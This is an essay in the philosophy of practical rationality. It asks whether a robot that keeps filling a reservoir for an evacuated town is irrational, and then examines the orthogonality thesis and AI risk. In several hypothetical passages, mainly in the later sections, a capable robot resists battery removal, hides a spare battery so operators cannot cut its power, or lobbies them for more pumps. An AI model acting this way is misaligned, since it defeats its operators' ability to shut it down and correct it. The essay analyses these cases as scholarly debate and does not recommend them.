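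A trader could still sell this robot water at 1,000 dollars a litre until the town's treasury was empty. The operators would be horrified, but this is not a money pump, because a money pump has to leave the agent worse off by its own standards. The robot has more water than before and never cared about dollars. An agent with an odd goal may fail to protect whatever the goal leaves out, which is a good reason not to build one, but the odd goal does not make the agent vulnerable to a money pump.

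Not everybody accepts money-pump arguments. Filipović cites a review of over a hundred studies, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, that found no evidence that people with inconsistent preferences become money pumps. He also points out that someone who takes the first acceptable option, rather than holding out for the best, can have cyclic preferences without becoming a money pump. These objections do not help anyone who wants to condemn the robot, because if they succeed, they weaken the case for the axioms and leave the theory with fewer grounds for criticising any agent.

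### A utility function for any behaviour

The robot has passed the theory's test, but the test may be so easy that passing it means little. Let $h$ be a history, a complete record of what an agent has observed and done so far, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action after each history. Then define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

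and add up the scores over time. An agent that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, and no behaviour can score more per step. (The construction needs one repair. An agent might do better by breaking its policy once, if that let it survive longer and collect more points. So the function should give 0 for every step after the first departure.)

A robot might fill the reservoir on Mondays, empty it on Tuesdays and drive in circles for the rest of the week. Under a utility function that gives the highest value to whatever the agent does, the robot maximises expected utility, and so does a stone, if lying still counts as a policy.

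Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still rules out some preferences. It concerns preferences among gambles over a given set of outcomes, and if the outcomes are water levels, a robot can rank them in a circle, which the theorem's axioms forbid. The trick works because the function scores entire histories, including the agent's own actions. An observer who watches one history sees the robot choose it over all the others, and a single choice cannot form a cycle.

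Some AI safety researchers have argued that a very capable AI would leave no inconsistencies for others to exploit, so we should expect it to maximise expected utility. It would therefore pursue some goal relentlessly, protecting itself and gathering resources along the way. Critics object to the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing a goal relentlessly. The robot that drives in circles maximises expected utility without steering the world towards anything. If a timer controls its motors, it will not resist when someone comes to remove the battery, whereas a robot that wanted to drive in as many circles as possible might well resist. The two could behave identically until the battery is at stake, and a utility function fits both. So we cannot tell whether an agent has a goal in any sense worth worrying about just from knowing that some utility function fits it.

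Defenders reply that their argument was always about agents that care how the world turns out. They say that consistency does have consequences for such agents, and that developers select for them by training AI systems on the results of long tasks. This claim about what people build may be a good prediction, but it does not follow from the axioms. Some who think the critics have missed the point of the original argument still concede this.

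The same concession affects how much it means that the robot is not irrational under the theory. If all we know is that some utility function fits the robot's behaviour, the robot would have passed whatever it did in the evacuated town. We know more about the litre-counting robot, because we stipulated that its engineers gave it a utility function that counts litres, so it would fail if it left the pump idle. It could fail only because of that stipulation, since the axioms alone would also allow a utility function that values obedience to its own policy.

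### Broome's problem of dividing outcomes

So the axioms rule out any preferences only once we have specified what the outcomes are. Broome argues that a Humean has no acceptable way to specify them.

His example, which Filipović retells, is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences form a cycle, yet he can explain them. He prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he doesn't want to be a coward, and he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured.

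The obvious defence of Maurice is that staying at home is two different outcomes for him, one cowardly and one not. He then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice, so there is no cycle. Maurice's case is not unusual. Mamou gives an example from Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the only other choice is the big one.

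But anyone with cyclic preferences can use the same defence. Filipović invents an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we divide Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences also stop being cyclic. This works for any cycle. So if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity rules out no preferences, and the moderate Humean's position becomes the extreme one.

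Bass has a similar worry about the redescriptions that make it rational to honour sunk costs. Someone who keeps a deathbed promise to his own disadvantage, when nobody else would know if he broke it, can say that he is protecting a present asset, his status as a promise-keeper. Someone who drives on to a dismal weekend because he has paid the deposit can then say that he is protecting his status as a person who honours sunk costs. Bass suspects a trick, since rewording has turned a difference in the past into a present asset. Yet he sees nothing in the standard theory that allows the first excuse and rules out the second.

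Broome proposes limiting how outcomes can be divided. One version counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another lets people draw whatever distinctions they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. The two versions have much the same effect. Cowardice might count as such a difference, because if staying at home really is cowardly, that makes it a worse outcome. Herb's feelings about Volkswagen presumably would not count as one.

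Either version requires a judgment about which differences it is rational to care about, and Humeans refuse to make such judgments. Broome therefore concludes, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

The judgments can also be hard to make. In a variation that Filipović describes, Maurice would spend an evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. It is difficult to decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome without first deciding whether Maurice's preferences are reasonable, which is what we wanted to find out.

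A money pump can't settle how outcomes should be divided, because it has to assume an answer. Suppose Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home. Then someone offers him mountaineering again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays to go. He is back where he started with less money, even though his ranking of the four finer outcomes is transitive. Broome thinks this is no evidence against Maurice, because the new offer changed what he had. It is like stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the exploiter knew nothing that Maurice did not. Whoever is right, the argument treats "staying at home" as one outcome throughout.

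### Dreier's answer

James Dreier tries to keep the theory Humean. In *Rational preference* (1996), he says he hopes decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, because he finds the Humean view attractive and thinks it would have to rely heavily on decision theory.

Dreier proposes that describing outcomes more finely introduces further preferences, which can still be inconsistent. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is on offer. But he can ask himself which he would prefer if he could take the cowardice away. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical. If Maurice would still prefer mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even when the outcomes are redescribed.

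Only whether Maurice minds cowardice matters, so nobody else has to decide whether it is worth minding. Dreier would ask him whether he really cares how mountaineering compares with the particular alternative of staying at home. Maurice would be irrational if he had not noticed the cycle in his preferences, or if he had noticed it but did not care about any such comparison.

Filipović accepts that people can know their non-practical preferences but doubts that the test excludes enough. Herb may well say that he prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and add whatever other imaginary preferences transitivity requires. He would then pass the test, though his choices still look circular. Mamou objects that the test can be applied to the wrong pair of options. His Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason: Rome makes her homesick only when she could have stayed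 at home, so asking her about home without cowardice reveals nothing. Dreier could reply that Mauricette distinguishes two versions of Rome, not of home, and that we should test the distinction she makes, but Mamou thinks that checking every such preference would ask too much of people.

Mamou's defence is that decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. Whether the description is a good one is a question for another theory. Herb therefore cannot redescribe his options after someone has caught him in a cycle, but he could still have cared about the pairings all along.

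Filipović would count staying at home as one outcome instead of dividing it more finely. He would accept that rationality doesn't require transitivity in every setting, so Maurice's cyclic preferences can be rational in theirs. This keeps the axioms strict where they apply, but it still requires an account of where they apply.

### Can the silence about ends be complete?

The axioms forbid nothing until someone specifies which differences between outcomes matter. If the agent specifies them, as Dreier and Mamou propose, the theory needs no judgement about ends. The litre-counting robot then satisfies the axioms, since it cares only about litres.

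But this works only for agents that have something to report. Suppose a robot chooses between water levels in a reservoir by following a table: full over half-full, half-full over empty, and empty over full. We could read the table as ranking three outcomes in a circle, but we could equally read it as consistently comparing six outcomes, each a water level paired with its alternative. Dreier would ask the robot whether it cares about the pairings, but the robot may have nothing besides the table on which to base an answer. To still call it irrational, we have to decide that a full reservoir is the same outcome whatever the alternative was, and the axioms do not justify that decision.

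If the judgment comes from outside the agent, as Broome proposes, the theory can condemn some pointless goals. Suppose nothing makes it rational to prefer a full reservoir to an empty one when nobody will ever drink from it. Under Broome's requirement, the robot must then be indifferent between them, so its preference for more litres is irrational.

Even so, the robot could meet Broome's requirement and keep pumping. If it became indifferent between a full reservoir and an empty one, it would also be indifferent between pumping and stopping, and could rationally do either. The requirement rules out only preferences that nothing justifies. It does not require the robot to care about anything the pumping wastes, such as the town's electricity, and one would have to add such a requirement to make pumping irrational.

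So defenders of the theory can avoid judging ends altogether if they let each agent's own concerns determine what counts as an outcome and accept that some very strange patterns of choice will count as rational. If they find that too permissive, they have to make judgments about what is worth caring about. Those judgments might count against a preference for storing water in an empty town, but they would need support from a theory of value or of reasons, because the axioms contain neither.

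## Do other theories of rationality condemn it?

The litre-counting robot is irrational only if instrumentalism is false. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines this as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Some philosophers reject it because they think certain ends are not worth having. Others argue that the duty to take suitable means makes no sense without reasons for ends, or that people plainly do reason about what to want. Only some theories that reject instrumentalism imply that a robot is irrational if it keeps pumping when it knows the town is empty.

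### Ends that are not worth pursuing

On a value-based theory, an agent has reason to pursue an end only if something about the end makes it worth pursuing. Reasons then pass from ends to means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls transmission. If nothing makes stored water worth having in an empty town, no reason passes to pumping it. The theory can also count things that the robot's utility function leaves out, such as the value of electricity to the operators, so the robot ought to switch off the pump. Broome's requirement of indifference does not imply this by itself.

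The theory treats the eccentric's robot the same way, because it doesn't matter whether a goal once had a reason behind it. But then someone has to explain what is wrong with wanting a great deal of water in one place, when a full reservoir in an empty valley might be beautiful or good for birds. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, gives the example of someone intent on erecting a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in their backyard. He allows that this might be stupid or irrational, but says that a theory of instrumental rationality is concerned only with whether the builder goes about it coherently and efficiently.

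Derek Parfit devised a case in which an end seems irrational although it rests on no false belief. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. On Monday he would therefore choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he does not believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less. Parfit considers this preference irrational because the day a pain falls on is no reason to mind it less.

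Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 article. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports a difficulty her article raises with the example, which is that his preferences change at midnight. Before Tuesday he will choose agony for that day, and once Tuesday comes he will want to avoid it. Suppose he always values a mild pain on Wednesday at −1, but values agony on Tuesday at 0 on Monday and at −100 on Tuesday itself. On Monday he pays a little to swap the mild pain for the agony, and on Tuesday he pays to swap back. He ends up with the pain he started with and has paid twice. This may be what strikes us as irrational about him, and if so, the example doesn't show that a preference can be irrational on its own.

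We can remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind the agony on Tuesday either. But then it is hard to imagine what his agony is like, and anyone who thinks pain is bad partly because we hate it may doubt that anything bad happens to him. On Street's general view, an agent's reasons depend on what it values and on what follows from those values, so a fully coherent man with this pattern of concern would have no reason to change it. He would also be so unlike anyone we know that our reaction to him is weak evidence.

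The litre-counting robot does better than Parfit's man on both counts. It values a litre equally on every day of the week, so its Monday self and its Tuesday self agree, and it draws no arbitrary line. The robot that counts litres only while somebody lives in the town does make an exception, but most of us think that exception is sensible. To condemn the litre-counter, a value-based theorist has to say that everything it cares about is worthless. That is a bolder claim than Parfit's, because his man has a perfectly good concern with an arbitrary exception.

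### Korsgaard's argument from means to ends

Instrumentalists accept that we are required to take the means to our ends. Christine Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this requirement can exist only if there are also ends that we are required to have.

Part of Korsgaard's case is a dilemma, which Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, reconstructs and tries to answer. If an agent's ends are whatever it pursues, it cannot fail to pursue them, and a principle that nobody can break cannot guide anybody. So the instrumentalist must allow that an agent's ends can differ from what it pursues. He might say that its ends are what it has reason to want, but that means judging ends. Or he might say that they are what it "really" wants. Korsgaard replies that he must then claim that the agent ought to pursue what it really wants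 instead of doing what it is about to do, and that this "ought" does not come from the principle about means.

The gap exists for the robot because we stipulated that it has a built-in utility function, which it could fail to maximize. Korsgaard would ask why the robot ought to maximize that function, and "because that gets more litres" does not answer her question.

Korsgaard's own answer is that to will an end is to commit oneself to realising it, so an agent who wills an end and neglects the means breaks her own commitment. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (Wallace 2001) notes that we are under no genuine requirement to take the means to everything we happen to desire, which suggests that an end needs some backing of this kind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the same essay, objects that people also have ends in which they see nothing good. They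 can also pursue those ends competently or incompetently, and Korsgaard's account seems unable to explain why.

If Korsgaard is right that there is no reason to store the water, the robot's defenders can no longer say that reason requires it to pump. But it doesn't follow that reason forbids pumping. To condemn the robot, Korsgaard would need to show that pumping thwarts some end the robot is required to have.

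### Two Humean replies

Hubin accepts that there must be a gap between ends and behaviour, but he denies that explaining it requires reasons for ends. In his example, Amelia wants above all a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She pursues harmony because she believes it will lead there, but only standing up to her mother would. The advice to stand up for herself has content because she isn't already doing it, and it relies only on what Amelia herself values.

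Hubin thinks that a different worry lies behind Korsgaard's dilemma. The following three claims together imply that no action is ever rationally advisable:

- An action is advisable only because it serves one of the agent's ends.
- An end cannot pass on a reason unless there is a reason for the end.
- Nobody can assess ultimate ends as rational or irrational in themselves.

Hubin gives up the middle claim and defends this with an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid if it passes the tests in a legal system's most basic rule. That rule is itself neither valid nor invalid, and it has its role because people accept it. Similarly, Hubin says, an agent's ultimate ends are brute facts about its psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable. An action's being rationally advisable consists in its standing in the right relation to those facts.

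On this view, someone who calls pumping advisable for the robot means only that it serves what the robot values, and is not recommending it. Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. Likewise, an operator could agree that pumping is advisable for the robot and still cut off its power.

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, is more radical. He accepts Korsgaard's claim that a requirement about means would need further requirements of reason, but he argues that there are none, so there is no requirement about means either. He argues that any real command of reason must be possible to break and reasonable to expect of everyone. A command to take the necessary means to whatever one desires fails the second test. Under that command, a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring would have to steal one if he could get it no other way.

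Allowing the man to give up his end instead answers the ring example, but Finlay offers another. Someone who values world peace may believe it can be achieved only by killing half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace. If Finlay is right, the robot violates no requirement of reason whether it pumps or not.

Hubin's reply has a weak point when applied to a machine. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn couldn't see how this bizarre state would give the man even a slight reason to do so. Hubin agrees, but answers that a mere disposition is not a way of valuing anything. A person disposed to fall asleep in department meetings does not therefore value sleeping in them.

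A robot that switches on a pump looks a lot like Quinn's man. If its utility function is only a mechanism that drives the pump, the robot has no point of view in Hubin's sense, and so none from which pumping is advisable. Hubin can defend the robot only if it values litres, and he leaves open what valuing requires beyond a disposition to act.

### Could the robot reason its way to stopping?

Bernard Williams also thought that reasons start from what an agent already cares about, but he allowed that deliberation from there could give it a wide range of reasons. On his account, an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead it to do that thing from its present motives. In his example, a drinker wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Sound deliberation would correct her belief about the bottle, so her desire would not lead her to drink what is in it.

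Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional reactions among an agent's motives. He also thought deliberation included more than finding means to an end. An agent might work out how to fit several projects together, or imagine an outcome vividly and find that she no longer wants it.

The robot that counts residents only has to learn of the evacuation to conclude that it should stop. The robot that counts litres already knows the facts, and it has no other projects to fit around this one. Someone who had spent her life filling the reservoir might picture the empty streets and lose the desire to continue, because she would remember whom the water was for. The litre-counting robot can picture the same streets in more detail, but it will still score the outcome at a million litres. Williams's account therefore gives it no reason to stop.

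The robot would have a reason to stop if it also cared about not annoying its operators. If avoiding their annoyance were worth 50,000 litres to it, that reason would be weak beside the 900,000 litres it expects from pumping. On Williams's account, if a man treats his wife badly and nothing in his motives could lead him to do better, we may call him cruel or selfish, but we should not say he has a reason to change. Likewise, the operators may call the robot wasteful even if it has no reason to stop.

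Much depends on what "sound deliberation" includes. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) argues against the idea that practical deliberation only uncovers what we already wanted. A heroin addict does want heroin, in a familiar sense, but deliberation is supposed to settle whether he ought to want it. If sound deliberation includes recognising that some ends are not worth pursuing, and if that recognition can move an agent, then deliberation might lead the litre-counter to stop. But this result would depend on the recognition, and a Humean will ask which of the robot's motives the recognition came from.

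### How people reason about final ends

Instrumentalists challenge anyone who claims that we reason about final ends to say what could support a practical conclusion except a goal or desire that one already has. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a dissertation that argues against instrumentalism, states this challenge fairly. One response is to look at how people actually reason about final ends.

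Aurel Kolnai rejected Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means, arguing that choosing means also brings our ends into question. For example, a council that learns its reservoir would flood a village has to ask how much it wants a reservoir. Henry Richardson described reasoning that makes a vague end more specific in light of one's other ends. If the council's end is a secure water supply, it may specify this as a full reservoir while people live in the town. After they move to the camp, it may keep the same end but specify it as a working well there.

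Specification needs an end that leaves something open, and Tenenbaum thinks nearly all human ends do. Someone writing a book has not settled in advance how good or how long it must be, or when it must be finished. Tenenbaum faults decision theory for demanding a complete ranking where people have none. He sees no need to decide whether a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job is better than one in which he reads 3,181 and works slightly more.

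Experimental evidence suggests that people often construct their preferences as they go. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes a study in which students considered two jobs, one paying 31,500 dollars with 15 days of holiday and the other paying 36,500 dollars with 5. When asked to choose, most preferred the higher salary. When asked instead what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as good as the first job, most gave answers implying that they preferred the job with the longer holiday. Kim concludes that a theory which only requires preferences to be coherent is incomplete, because rationality should also govern how we construct them.

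None of this applies to the litre-counting robot. Its utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it has no vague ends to specify and no preferences left to construct. People rely on vague ends and unformed preferences when they reason about ends, but completeness, which expected-utility theory requires of every rational agent, rules them out.

David Schmidtz's account comes closer to the robot's situation. He noticed that we can achieve some ends only by acquiring others. A student who wants a career to devote herself to may choose medicine. She then cares about curing patients for its own sake, not as a means to having a career. But she had a reason to adopt that final end, and if medicine makes her wretched, she can return to that reason and reconsider.

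So a final end can lose its point for the agent who has it. In the robot's case, though, the reason for the end belongs to the engineers, not to the robot. The engineers can ask what the litres were for and rewrite the function. The robot could learn from its manual what the litres were for, but that would give it a reason to reconsider only if it cared about what the engineers had wanted.

### Acting against one's own judgment

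In the fifth case from the beginning, a robot assesses its own objective, concludes that water in an empty town is worth nothing, and goes on pumping. A critic doesn't need a theory of value to fault the robot, because it is acting against its own assessment.

In her lecture, Korsgaard distinguishes this kind of failure from a mistake. A robot that hasn't heard about the evacuation is only mistaken, since pumping makes sense given what it believes. The robot in the fifth case has its facts right but fails to act on the conclusion it draws from them.

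The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the relevant requirement Krasia. It says that if an agent believes reason requires it to do something, rationality requires it to do it. The robot's conclusion that the water is worthless is not quite enough for Krasia to apply, because one can think an activity such as doodling is worthless and see nothing against it. The robot must also believe that it ought to stop, perhaps because of the electricity it uses.

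Akrasia applies even when the agent's belief about what it ought to do is false. Suppose a family has secretly stayed behind and drinks from the reservoir. There is then excellent reason to keep pumping, and the robot happens to be doing what it should. But if it believes it ought to stop, its action still conflicts with its judgment.

The robot may still be rational in how it pursues its goal. The encyclopedia describes a woman who knows that she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but who poisons the office coffee because the plan requires it. She violates Krasia but satisfies another requirement, because she takes the means to her end. The same is true of a robot that judges its goal worthless but maintains its pump well.

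Niko Kolodny suggests that charges of irrationality seem to have force because they point out what people already think they have reason to do. Such a charge works on the robot in the fifth case, but it cannot work on a litre-counter with no opinion about its goal, because we would have nothing to remind it of.

Expected-utility theory contains probabilities and utilities, and a judgment about what one ought to do is neither. We might try to bring it in as a belief. Let the robot give a probability of 0.99 to the claim that water in an empty town is worthless, and let running the pump cost the equivalent of 10,000 litres. Its utility function counts litres whether or not they are worth anything, so

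$$EU(\text{pump}) = 0.99 \times 900{,}000 + 0.01 \times 900{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 890{,}000$$

The probability has no effect, and the robot should pump. Now suppose a second robot has the same opinion about the water, but its utility function counts litres only if they are worth having. The first 900,000 becomes 0, and pumping comes to 9,000 − 10,000 = −1,000, so this robot should stop. The opinion affects what the second robot should do only because that robot's preferences depend on whether the water is worth having.

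The other way to bring the judgment in is to identify it with a preference. Kim notes that the philosopher Daniel Hausman understands the preferences in economic theory as judgments that take everything into account. On that reading, a robot that judges stopping better on the whole prefers to stop, so it is irrational under the theory if it keeps pumping. But a robot that judged pumping better and switched itself off would be equally irrational, because the fault lies in choosing an option the robot ranks lower, not in the goal.

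A decision theorist could add an axiom requiring an agent to prefer whatever it believes it ought to choose. The four existing axioms do not imply this. The new axiom would also have to refer to the agent's beliefs about what it ought to choose, which the rest of the theory does not represent.

### What the agent has to be like

On value-based grounds, we can judge that the robot ought to be off without assuming anything about its mind, just as we can judge that a tap left running ought to be off. The robot also counts as irrational on this view only if it can recognise the empty town as a reason to stop and act on that reason. Korsgaard's account requires an agent that commits itself to ends. A robot that only runs the function its engineers installed has arguably never done so, and if it left the pump idle, we would treat that as a malfunction rather than as irrationality.

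Krasia applies to the robot only if the robot makes judgments about what it ought to do, and it may be hard to tell whether it does. Suppose its display reads "Storing water here is worthless." This could be a prediction of what the operators would say, or a summary of what most people think. Neither would put the robot in conflict with itself, just as an atheist doesn't contradict herself by reporting what a church teaches.

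We could tell that the robot had reached a judgment of its own only from the rest of its behaviour. If its assessments of its ends never affected what it did, we would have little reason to treat them as judgments about what to do. But if they always determined what it did, it could never act against one. The fifth case therefore requires an agent whose judgments about its ends usually govern its actions but do not on this occasion.

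## Would a more capable agent see that its goal is pointless and drop it?

The litre-counting robot keeps filling a reservoir for an empty town. A common reaction is that it must be too stupid to see that this is pointless, and that a cleverer machine would see it and stop. This is a prediction about what capable machines will do, and it could be false even if the value-based theories of the last section are right that the robot ought to stop.

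### Intelligence and goals as separate dimensions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) rejects this prediction. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is called "orthogonal" because it treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, with a possible agent at almost every point.

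He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. The litre-counting robot can become more intelligent in this sense by learning to forecast the river's flow, or to persuade its operators to buy a second pump, without forming an opinion about whether water is worth storing.

Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include good judgment about ends. He takes no side on whether Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational. He needs to claim only that the man could plan superbly, and so be very intelligent, while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires. Someone who thinks the robot's goal is absurd can therefore still accept the orthogonality thesis.

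There are exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. Storing as much water as possible is not one of these exceptions, because the goal is simple to state and does not concern the robot's own intelligence.

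The thesis also does not establish which goals are likely. Bostrom notes that it concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a switch between this modest claim and a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. A machine's goals depend on who builds it and how. Our robot counts litres because its engineers chose a convenient measure, and no one could have predicted that from the thesis.

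### Paid to pump

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal one could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it intelligently. This requires only one suitable design for each goal, so some designs can be limited to certain goals. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or oddly complicated, and that its only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal. If the goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, the agent can't achieve it, but neither could any other agent.

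He argues for the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered us enormous wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would remember to eat, and we would do scientific research first if that led to more paperclips later. A mind that simply wanted paperclips would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well.

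We can compare the litre-counting robot with a contractor whom the aliens pay by the litre and who cares only about money. Let $L(\pi)$ be the expected number of litres that a plan $\pi$ stores, and let $w$ be the payment per litre. The robot ranks plans by $L(\pi)$, and the contractor ranks them by $w \times L(\pi)$. Since $w$ is positive, the rankings are identical. If the robot and the contractor are equally good at forecasting and at thinking of plans, neither will store more water than the other.

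If studying electricity is a way to store more water, a capable robot will work that out and study it, even if it has no curiosity about electricity. So a lack of curiosity need not make the robot fall behind.

A more serious difference is that the contractor is paid and the robot is not, so she can admit that storing the water is pointless and still carry on. Suppose that any mind that wanted water for its own sake would lose the desire once it noticed that the water was useless. To keep the robot pumping, its engineers would have to prevent it from noticing, and this could make it less capable. A robot that couldn't think about what reservoirs are for might fail to predict, as the contractor would, that the operators will come to switch it off.

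Yudkowsky calls such a blind spot a defect of reflectivity. He accepts that the strong form would be false if an agent needed this defect to want paperclips. The payment test shows that the goal poses no special problem for planning, but it doesn't show whether the robot would abandon the goal after noticing that it is pointless.

### Understanding the sentence "this goal is pointless"

Suppose the engineers hide nothing from the robot, and it reads everything people have written about value. It understands the sentence "storing water here is pointless" as well as anyone. It can predict who will agree with the sentence and explain what would make it false.

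The robot still compares plans by how many litres it expects from each, so the sentence affects its choice only if it bears on that number. It does, because operators who believe the sentence are likely to cut the power. A capable robot will take that into account and perhaps hide a spare battery. But nothing in the sentence makes pumping score lower than stopping if the battery works.

On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximiser only has to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and none of these questions contains the word "better" or "justified". Even when it rewrites its own code, it predicts how many paperclips the new code will lead to, without considering whether the code is justified.

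If a highly intelligent machine keeps making paperclips, that is no evidence that paperclips are as well justified a goal as human welfare, because the machine never assesses whether its goal is justified. In the same way, a highly intelligent robot that keeps pumping water for an empty town gives us no evidence that the pumping is worthwhile.

According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a machine with general intelligence would use that intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". But it could conclude that its goals are pointless and still use its intelligence to achieve them. The robot in the last section had a low opinion of the water, but that opinion made no difference to what it should do.

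The prediction that a more intelligent machine would stop therefore depends on whether greater intelligence would make an agent that only counts litres care whether they are worth having.

### What someone who denies the thesis has to claim

Armstrong argues that it would be very strange if high intelligence ruled out a particular goal. If no highly capable agent could want to fill a reservoir in an empty town, then no training method or course of evolution could produce such an agent. A human society desperate to build one would fail even with a million years and enormous resources.

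He also argues that we could give a machine a goal in the way a threat gives one to a person. Someone with a gun to her head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make her less intelligent. We could build a machine with one part that acts as the gunman and another that acts as the victim. The first part measures the water level and threatens to erase the second if the level is too low. The second is a capable planner whose goal is to survive. The first part can be quite simple, since it only has to read a gauge.

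The planner in this machine can understand that nobody needs the water and still have a reason to pump. Filling the reservoir may not be a final goal of the machine as a whole, since for the planner it is only a means of survival. Armstrong uses an informal test in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The machine passes that test, and anyone trying to drain the reservoir would find it as persistent as the litre-counting robot.

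Another of his arguments uses an oracle, a system far more intelligent than we are that accurately predicts the results of possible actions. We could connect it to a robot of ordinary intelligence that wants to store as much water as possible. The robot would ask how much water each plan would store and carry out the best one, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to say that nobody could build the oracle, even though every highly capable agent must be able to predict the results of its actions. They might reply that a mind can't predict so well unless it cares about the right things, but they would then have to explain why a robot that wants water couldn't get good forecasts.

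Armstrong disputes the view that highly intelligent machines would all converge on the same few goals. Designers who wanted their machines to have other goals would try to prevent this, so nearly all of them would have to fail, even if they knew about the danger. He also thinks the idea owes much of its appeal to its wording. To him, it sounds plausible that all rational beings would adopt the same morality, but ridiculous that all very efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

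He doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could actually build, only to have made it more likely.

### Does general intelligence include reflecting on goals?

A chess computer doesn't feed the hungry because it knows only about chess. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this makes it a poor guide to the machines people worry about. They criticise an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But they think an AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence like ours but greater, and ours includes the ability to reflect on goals.

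Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A program that knows only the board can't do this, but it isn't dangerous either. To be dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it will lose if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can widen its view this far would stop before considering whether some things matter more than winning.

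If the reservoir robot can only adjust the speed of the pump, it can't make plans against its operators. To make such plans, it would have to understand evacuation orders, electricity bills and what people want. It would be odd if a machine that understood all this couldn't consider whether the water was worth storing. Müller and Cannon add that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones.

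Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent AI could indeed reflect on its goals, but would need a criterion to decide whether one goal is better than another. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead still has its old goal while it decides. It will therefore compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will usually keep the old one.

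Häggström also thinks the word "accessible" is ambiguous. Calling a thought accessible to an AI might mean that the AI can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can come to believe it. A superintelligent AI can consider anything we can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to come to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

He applies this to a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, and to the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "leads to more wins", the claim is false, and the machine, being intelligent, will reject it. If "better" means something else, such as "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine may accept the claim but not care.

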